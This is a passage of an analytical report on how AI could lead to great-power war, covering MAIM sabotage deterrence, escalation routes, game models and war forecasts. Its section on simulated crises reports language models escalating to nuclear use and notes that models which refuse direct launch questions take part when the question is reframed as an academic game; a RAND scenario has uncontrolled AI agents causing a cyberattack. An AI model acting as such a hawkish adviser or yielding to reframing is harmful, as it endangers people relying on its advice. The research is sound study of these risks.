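| Effect of strong defences | A state may think it can strike first and survive | A state may think it can race without interference |
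| Sign of success | Nobody uses the weapons | Nobody reaches superintelligence alone, though some sabotage may occur |

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas under MAIM states would enforce the rules by striking first.

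Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja accept that the structures differ. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote this before the war of 2026, which still did not end the programme and so makes the comparison less encouraging.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and find none of them clearly present in MAIM. One of these features is that a state knows who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on this, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a government even if it would never learn who sabotaged it.

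*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes early sabotage partly to warn a state that it has crossed a line. But it also recommends attacks that can be mistaken for software bugs, because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them, and a state that makes this mistake will not learn that it has crossed a line.

### Whether rivals could see a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting a rival's chips and data centres is an unreliable way to measure its progress, because better algorithms can matter as much as hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers admitted that it had surprised them. A secret government project could be even harder to track. Arnold adds that spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods,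 so monitoring might speed up the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but intelligence mistakes do more damage when governments have a policy of acting on them.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to sabotage only dangerous projects until inspections show which ones are dangerous. To get inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI.

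### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks has given a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about the last moment at which a rival could react. An earlier line would be hard to draw because models that are better at programming are usually also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous progress would also cover a lot of useful progress. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training.

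A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. Suppose an American laboratory gradually hands its research over to AI. For simplicity, assume that AI does its share of the work almost instantly, so the remaining human work sets the pace. If AI's share is *s*, research runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would with people alone.

| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
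|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The first row uses Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude has led since August. Suppose the laboratory's share rises from there to 90% over two years, while people still choose the projects and approve large experiments. China protests at 50%, and the United States answers that every software company now works this way. If China attacked at 80%, it would have to explain why it was doing so over a change much like those it had already accepted.

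Going from 80% to 90% automation adds more speed than all the earlier steps together. Research then runs at the tenfold pace that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn about, even though it is not fully automated. The actual speedup would be smaller because experiments need time and chips. If China privately decided to act at 70%, the United States would not know that it had to stop there.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid. But bringing down a power grid is plainly hostile, while AI research is a normal business activity that gradually becomes more dangerous.

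Delaney's review for IAPS draws a closer comparison, with NATO's defense of its airspace. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a member state shoots it down, and Delaney thinks this uncertainty makes Russia more cautious. Russian aircraft and drones have still continued to enter NATO airspace. If ambiguity worked equally well for AI, it might prevent a sudden, obvious bid for dominance but allow a lot of gradual progress.

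### Whether sabotage would be fast and effective enough

Abecassis warns that an intelligence recursion might move too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, superintelligence arrives months or years after a recursion starts. Mazarr expects slower and more uneven progress, with many small steps and no single moment at which one country could impose its will on everyone.

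MAIM works poorly if recursive self-improvement is very fast, because rivals have no time to act, or very slow, because they have no obvious moment to act and perhaps no dominance to prevent. It makes most sense if the process takes months and rivals can see it speeding up. Even then, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr points out that this would let it defeat its rival's strategy, which gives the leading state a reason to race faster and its rival a reason to strike earlier.

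Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND add that a state might not fear sabotage much, since sabotage would at worst take away the project that the state would lose anyway by giving in to the threat.

A simple example shows how strong the threat would have to be. Suppose a state values success at 100 and the project costs 10. If sabotage has a chance *q* of stopping the project for good, the state can expect to gain

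100 × (1 − *q*) − 10

by going ahead, compared with 0 if it gives up. The threat deters it only if *q* is above 90%. Sabotage that usually causes a delay would fall far short of this.

The rival could threaten to do more than stop the project. If *q* is only 50%, the rival would have to add a punishment worth more than 80 whenever the sabotage succeeded. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret trying. He thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would make escalation much more likely.

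Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. In the example, if protection raised the project's cost to 40, sabotage would need only a 60% chance of success to deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat to push states towards less risky research methods. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might give up even when the calculation favoured going ahead, because failure could lose them an enormous investment or start a war.

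### How a false alarm could escalate

The victim might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. After Iran struck Amazon's data centres in March 2026, CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* called for a clear US policy to deter such attacks. China might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

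Escalating gradually would also be harder for China than for the United States. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear if China fired them at American data centres.

Arnold describes a false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Suppose American analysts initially put the chance of a secret Chinese recursion project at 5%. They think China would build such a stockpile 80% of the time if it had a secret project and 20% of the time if it didn't. Seeing the stockpile should raise their estimate to about 17%. The president considers this enough for covert sabotage, and hackers damage the cooling systems at two sites. At that estimate, about five out of six such attacks would hit a harmless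 project.

China discovers the malicious code, moves its chips to guarded sites and turns foreign visitors away. After an attack, a China with no secret project would do this almost as readily as one with a secret project. If the probabilities are 80% and 90%, this secrecy should raise the American estimate that China has a secret project only from 17% to 19%. But many analysts would not know about the covert operation. If they thought a China with no secret project would become this secretive only 20% of the time, they would raise their estimate to 49% and might recommend an overt attack. Chinese leaders know that they have no secret project, so they may conclude that the United States is trying to cripple their economy.

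Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared this kind of spiral. They predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates the danger of premature attacks, and that MAIM would reduce this danger because states would start with small steps, explain them and accept inspections. In the scenario, an inspection before the first attack could have shown what the chips were for. Without inspections, small steps are less reassuring, because the victim's reaction to minor sabotage can look like evidence of something worse.

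### Whether states would agree to stay vulnerable

MAIM also depends on states preferring mutual vulnerability to protecting their own projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that protecting a data centre by building it underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the project, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

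Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a good argument for MAIM, because a government that can still interfere quietly has an alternative to bombing.

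It is much less clear that the leading country would agree to remain exposed. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if governments had not agreed on red lines. It would also keep open the possibility of an American victory. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks.

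Weak security has other drawbacks. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor them and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also says laboratories should protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors. A laboratory will have trouble keeping skilled criminals out if Chinese intelligence can easily get in.

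The country doing the sabotage would have to accept limits too. If China damaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, Delaney expects that the United States would escalate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but such agreements may not last. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

### Rarer attacks or more acceptable ones

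MAIM could make preventive attacks rarer by discouraging bids for dominance and giving frightened governments less violent ways to respond. It would also make attacks more acceptable, which is partly intended. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war and that sabotaging such a project is self-defence. They expect norms to become more tolerant of sabotage as governments understand the stakes.

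Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". That reluctance protects both countries, and MAIM would weaken it. Iran's strikes in the Gulf may already have weakened the taboo against attacking data centres.

MAIM could make bids for dominance less likely but make each bid more likely to provoke an attack, so the total number of attacks depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without MAIM there is a 30% chance that a state will bid for dominance and a 20% chance that a bid will provoke an attack, so the chance of an attack is 6%. If MAIM halved the chance of a bid to 15% but raised the chance that a bid would provoke an attack to 50%, the chance of an attack would rise to 7.5%, even before counting attacks on innocent projects.

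Both effects seem likely. If the United States and China allowed inspections, MAIM would probably make open attacks rarer but minor cyber sabotage routine. Without inspections, it would mainly give each government a respectable reason to attack on weak evidence. The second outcome currently looks more likely because the two countries trust each other so little.

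## Other ways AI could lead to war between great powers

Preventive attack is only one way in which AI could help to cause a great-power war. In July 2025 Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND described six routes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*:

- **Opportunism.** AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see new chances for aggression.
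- **Prevention.** Leaders attack because they fear that a rival is about to gain such an advantage.
- **Cheaper war.** AI lowers the human and material costs of fighting, so leaders are readier to fight.
- **Domestic upheaval.** AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders deflect public anger onto a foreign enemy.
- **Accidents.** A military AI system does something that nobody intended, which starts or worsens a crisis.
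- **Bad advice.** AI systems give leaders wrong or very hawkish recommendations.

The RAND researchers think these routes are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures limit the danger further.

Of those reasons, nuclear deterrence works best against leaders who would start a war deliberately, whether because of greed, fear or trouble at home. It does less to prevent accidents or decisions based on bad advice. In those cases, the RAND argument relies mainly on human oversight and careful crisis management, and AI could weaken both by leaving people less time to think.

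### Opportunism and cheaper war

In an opportunistic war, the attacker is the state that has gained power. The bargaining model gives some reason to doubt that such wars would be common, because a state that has become much stronger can usually get what it wants by demanding it. War becomes more likely if the other side does not believe the balance of power has changed, or if the stronger state expects its advantage to fade. For example, a country with a seven-month lead in cyber weapons might want to use them before its rival catches up.

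Matan Chorev of RAND, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI advantages into geopolitical dominance. They would still depend on other countries for resources, inputs and markets. This dependence gives a leader a reason to be patient, but it would not matter much to one who wanted to win a single piece of territory quickly.

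If AI reduces the losses from war, it can upset a settlement that both sides used to accept. Suppose each state has an even chance of winning, and fighting would inflict losses on each worth 20% of what is at stake. Each will then accept any share above 30%. If AI cuts those losses to 5%, each wants at least 45%. A state that used to accept 40% now has a reason to fight unless its rival gives up another 5 percentage points. The rival should be willing to do so, but governments find it hard to hand over territory because military technology has changed.

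AI will probably give large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems a growing cost advantage over small numbers of very advanced weapons, at least for some tasks, according to a RAND report described in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

Uncrewed weapons can also make a clash easier to settle. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Cheap drones may therefore make small clashes more common but each one less likely to escalate, though they do not reduce the harm a nuclear war would do.

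### Misjudging the balance of power

AI could worsen an old cause of war, misjudging who would win, which the RAND list does not include as a separate entry. Rendall and colleagues argue that because AI is so hard to count, two states might go to war, each expecting to win.

The bargaining model shows how optimistic they would have to be. Let state A put its own chance of winning at *x*, and let state B put its own chance at *y*. If war would cost them *a* and *b*, no deal can satisfy both when

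*x* + *y* > 1 + *a* + *b*

If the two governments agree about the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning, *x* and *y*, add up to 1, and a deal that both prefer to war always exists. With costs of 0.1 each, they can fight once both think their chance of winning is above 60%. With costs of 0.5 each, such a deal exists even if both are certain of victory. Mutual optimism is therefore much more likely to cause a war that both governments expect to stay limited than one they expect to go nuclear, though they may misjudge whether a war will stay limited.

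Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from about 3% to more than 25%, and none is much help in predicting who would win a naval battle.

Secrecy makes the problem harder to fix. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The attacker could not warn the state, because it would then repair the damage. Similarly, Japan could not reveal its war plan in 1904, because Russia would have prepared for it.

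### Domestic upheaval

The standard example of a war meant to distract the public is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The military government faced an economic crisis and large protests, and it expected Britain to accept the loss of the islands. A government looking for a distraction wants an easy victory, so a nuclear-armed great power is a poor choice of enemy.

The greater danger from unrest seems to be that it makes a crisis harder to settle. A leader whose voters had lost their jobs to AI, or whose party feared losing power, might feel unable to make a concession that would be routine in calmer times. A rival could also stir up the unrest. In the scenario for RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, China exploited American grievances about AI and jobs before attacking AI infrastructure. If a data centre burned down during genuine protests, the government would have to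 work out whether an angry citizen, a foreign agent or faulty wiring had caused the fire.

### Accidents and the speed of decisions

Armed forces already use AI to plan attacks. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war with Iran, using AI to help combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike plans. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the tools cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

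That protection is weaker when the human has less time to decide. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation if it pushes policymakers and commanders to react faster. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, and he broke protocol by not reporting the alert as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. A better AI system might have recognised the sunlight, but if a faster system had made the same mistake, Petrov's superiors could have had less time to doubt it.

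Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, because the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed, and because automation may appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic. But a promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions does not cover AI's role in producing the warnings and advice those humans receive.

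Great powers have handled fatal accidents before. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, and the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. If two autonomous aircraft collided, or one fired on the other, both governments might be unable to explain why, and each would have to trust the other's claim that nobody had ordered it.

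### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested large language models as decision-makers in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. An early version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training launched a full nuclear attack, explaining, "I just want to have peace in the world." Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

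Payne (2026) ran a much longer contest in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

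At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear escalation, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

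The finding most relevant to preventive war is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale was 175 without a time limit and 900 with one. It lost all four games without a time limit that it played against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. But a government that fears its window to act is closing also faces a deadline, and an AI adviser that behaved this way would be at its most hawkish when the government especially needed caution.

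The rules explain part of the violence. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that made a concession lost ground immediately. Some prompts also included the statement that the model's opportunity "may not come again". Payne reports preventive reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power, but this is weak evidence that models would reason this way on their own.

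In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and the model most likely to recommend nuclear use did so 1.9% of the time.

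These figures conflict less with Payne's than they seem to. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules, the models and the pressure that builds up over a long contest.

Inconsistency may be a bigger practical problem than aggression. In Jensen and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer all five times it was asked on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine it tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.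 Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Such experiments can show that a model's advice depends on its maker, the wording of the question, the language and the time limit, which is useful for a defence ministry to know before it relies on a model. But we cannot use them to estimate how often governments would go to war, because leaders have colleagues who argue with them, families in the cities at risk, and days or weeks to change their minds. Leaders also often make concessions, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did over Cuba. The models tested are now out of date, and their successors may behave differently.

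### Taiwan and the supply of chips

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, so a war there could start for reasons unrelated to AI. But Taiwan also makes nearly all the world's most advanced AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China is building its own chip industry while the West has no comparable alternative to Taiwan. It suggests that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage. Chinese leaders who believed this could see an invasion as a way to hold back American AI without attacking data centres in the United States.

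That advantage would take years to develop, because American data centres would keep running and the United States has roughly four times China's AI computing power. Even if the American total stopped growing, China would need about 19 years to catch up at the highest output expected from Huawei this year, or a little over four years if Huawei doubled its output every year.

A war would also make such growth difficult, since Chinese chipmakers need foreign equipment and China would lose the chips it imports or rents abroad. Still, a government that feared American AI enough might settle for slowing it down.

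Taiwan's chip industry can also discourage an invasion. China could not count on capturing working factories, because they depend on imported machines, spare parts and materials, and fighting could easily wreck them. Much of China's industry uses Taiwanese chips and would suffer if production stopped. American export limits weaken this deterrent where AI is concerned, because the fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it has to lose.

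Moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States would make an invasion less useful as a way to stop American AI, but it would also give Americans one less reason to defend the island. Neither effect is likely to decide whether China invades. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry, and its leaders have strong political reasons both to want the island and to fear a failed invasion.

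AI facilities could easily become targets once a war began. If American forces were using AI to choose targets in the Taiwan Strait, Chinese commanders would have an ordinary military reason to attack the computers running it. The same data centre might also be training the next frontier model, and the United States could not tell whether China meant to stop the targeting or the training. In 2026, Iran named American technology companies as targets, partly because of their suspected AI support for American forces.

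Such attacks would seem to add less risk if the countries were already fighting. They would also do more lasting damage, because the victim could not readily replace the chips it lost while Taiwanese factories were closed.

### Proxy wars and civil wars

Most research on AI and war concentrates on direct confrontation between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars deserve more attention because they could feed a larger one. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since the records begin in 1946. The paper describes three ways in which such wars could spread:

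- **Entrapment.** Great powers back opposite sides, and their clients drag them in. During the Cold War, patrons could deny involvement and had hours to decide how to respond. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could remove both safeguards.
- **A worse climate.** Local wars cause countries to change patrons, and AI-generated disinformation makes it harder for great powers to trust what they hear in a crisis.
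- **Weapons testing.** Armies try out military AI in local wars and share what they learn, which speeds up the arms race.

Kempkey and colleagues model entrapment as the number of smaller wars multiplied by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the chance of escalation, and the chance that efforts to defuse it fail. They don't estimate these values, but invented numbers show where the model is most sensitive. With 60 wars, a 10% chance of opposing involvement, a 5% annual chance of dangerous escalation and a 95% success rate in defusing it, there would be a great-power war about once every 67 years. If the success rate fell to 90%, the risk would double, so AI could do a lot of harm by making crisis diplomacy only slightly less reliable.

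The paper puts the Cold War rate of such escalation at zero and credits this to crisis management that succeeded, sometimes barely. No smaller war led to open war between the superpowers, but the Korean War began between two Korean governments and led to American and Chinese armies fighting each other. Korea also shows that a war between great powers can stay limited. Kempkey and colleagues judge that smaller wars will probably raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, but they stress that they are judging the direction of the effect, not its size.

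### How the routes compare

| Route | Needs transformative AI? | Could operate already? | Effect on preventive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunism | Probably, for a major war | Only over limited aims | Strong, because rivals fear becoming the target |
| Cheaper war | No | Yes, in small clashes | Modest, by making limited attacks look affordable |
| Misjudged balance | No | Yes | Strong if it makes a rival's lead look larger |
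| Domestic upheaval | Probably, or something close to it | Barely | Modest, by making concessions harder |
| Accidents and speed | No | Yes | Moderate, by leaving less time to check a warning |
| Bad advice | No | Yes | Potentially strong when leaders think time is short |
| War over Taiwan | No | Yes | Strong, because attacks on AI facilities seem to add less risk |
| Proxy and civil wars | No | Yes | Weak, unless they create a direct crisis |

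Preventive war over AI itself depends on leaders expecting a transformative shift. Most of the other routes need only today's technology, but several of them would worsen an existing crisis and rarely start one. Such a crisis is most likely over Taiwan, where several of these dangers could combine. Each side might overrate its chances of winning, rely on hurried advice from AI systems, and notice that the other's data centres had become legitimate military targets. The first missile strike on an American or Chinese AI laboratory could well happen during a war that began over something else.

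## What exercises, simulations and forecasts say about the likelihood

No great power is known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop a shift in power, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of such an attack from past cases. Researchers have had to use indirect evidence. They have run exercises in which officials and experts respond to imaginary AI crises, built mathematical models of the AI race, and asked people to forecast great-power war in general.

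### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people have two hours to advise the US president on an AI crisis. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. After discussing how to respond, they receive a second batch of news and advise the president again. RAND designed the series assuming that American policy on AGI will develop mostly in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to plan for in detail.

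Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 sessions and more than 1,400 hours of play across nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations, with players including policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. A RAND scenario about an AI-generated virus had 119 participants, drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

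Two Moonshots, a scenario that RAND ran six times, is especially relevant to preventive attack. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants wanted to know whether to believe either claim, and whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Many of their recommendations were fairly ordinary, such as more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

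RAND found that participants' views on the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who thought AGI would bring such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

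This supports the idea that leaders' beliefs about AGI would affect whether they attacked, but it doesn't show that participants wanted to attack China, because options that endanger stability could include anything from harsher economic pressure to sabotage. The causation may also run partly the other way, since people who already favour confrontation with China may more readily believe in a first-mover advantage. The willingness to bypass normal procedures is worrying either way, because slow staff work helped persuade American leaders not to bomb China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964.

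In four sessions, Robot Insurgency tested how participants would respond to a huge cyberattack on the United States without knowing who was responsible. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. A government that retaliated against China during that week would have attacked the wrong country. Participants wanted faster technical analysis, but much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, and the government would depend on network operators for information.

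The exercises are much better evidence of how people reason than of what governments will do. The players know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they all advise the same government, so no Chinese team can make a concession or retaliate. There have also been few sessions. Even if none of six groups had recommended an attack, the result would be statistically compatible with groups recommending one as often as 39% of the time. Girven describes the exercises' purpose as preparedness rather than prediction.

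### Two models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries. Each chooses once, at the same time and with the same information, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI first.

The country that comes first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of AI, its use to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers.

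A country that expects its rival to hold back will accelerate if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the country's average gain from improving its chance of being first. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, the left side is 20, and the result depends on whether the shared loss is above or below 20.

| Shared cost, *c* | Both hold back | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
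| 10 | 60 each | 70 for the faster country, 30 for the slower | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 50 for the faster country, 10 for the slower | 30 each |

If the shared loss from accelerating is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each instead of 60. If the loss is 30, the game is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too, because it will suffer the shared loss either way and accelerating improves its chance of being first. Fear of disaster therefore isn't enough to stop the race.

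A second version of the model has many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. The countries also receive smaller benefits from ordinary AI in each round. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it, with the payoffs from the first row of the table. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back is stable if it brings a country at least 1.1 more per round in ordinary benefits than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 10. An agreement that works while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse when both governments think it is close.

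Neither country can attack in this model, which is a serious omission for the question of preventive attack. War enters only as one of the dangers in the shared cost, which acceleration causes automatically. A small extension of the example shows why the omission matters. When both countries accelerate at a shared cost of 10, each has an expected payoff of 50. If one could spend 5 on sabotage that cut its rival's chance of being first from 50% to 25%, its own expected payoff would rise to 65 and its rival's would fall to 30. If both did this, the effects would cancel out and each would get 45, so the countries would face a second prisoner's dilemma over sabotage.

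*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a game. In the basic version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by adopting a policy of sabotage, whatever the other does. Later versions add repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition more intense and the situation less stable.

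The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often makes cooperation easier. A country that expects to deal with its rival for many years has a reason to protect its reputation, and Abraham and colleagues find that this can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. The two results come from different games, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much such findings depend on the modeller's assumptions.

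Root's sabotage result should also concern supporters of MAIM, because in the basic game both countries adopt a policy of sabotage instead of being deterred by the threat of it.

Both models suggest that cooperation is more likely when governments fear AI itself as well as each other. Root finds that adding the risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation can create conditions for cooperation. The participants in Two Moonshots who stressed safety reasoned similarly. But where attacks are possible, the same fear could also lead a government to strike a rival that refused to slow down.

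Neither model can be used to estimate how likely war is, because the modellers choose the payoffs. They are useful for working out which beliefs would have to change to make restraint worthwhile.

### Forecasts of great-power war

The table gives forecasts from late 2025 of war between particular countries, taken from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. They appeared as related forecasts on the pages of two questions, one about a war between China and Russia (havlickova.blanka, 2021) and one about a war between the United States and China (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021).

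| Event | Forecasters | Probability | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | 563 | 12% | havlickova.blanka |
| US–China war before 2050 | 60 | 15% | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL |
| Active warfare between the US and China before 2027 | 294 | 2.5% | MetaculusOutlooks and TomL |
| China–India war by 2035 | 169 | 12% | havlickova.blanka |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 394 | 9% | havlickova.blanka |

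A 12% chance over roughly nine years is about 1.4% a year. An earlier version of the same forecast, Metaculus' *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, gave 9% (range 5% to 20%) when 433 people had taken part.

The forecasts for 2035 and 2050 together imply an oddly sharp fall in risk. If both are right, the 15 years after 2034 add only three percentage points to the total, so the annual risk falls by more than four-fifths. Forecasters might believe that the next few years are exceptionally dangerous, perhaps because of Taiwan. A more mundane explanation is that different people answered the two questions, and only 60 answered the one about 2050.

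Forecasters also thought a war between China and India was as likely as one between China and the United States, although India is not close to leading in AI. This suggests territorial disputes explain much of the risk they saw.

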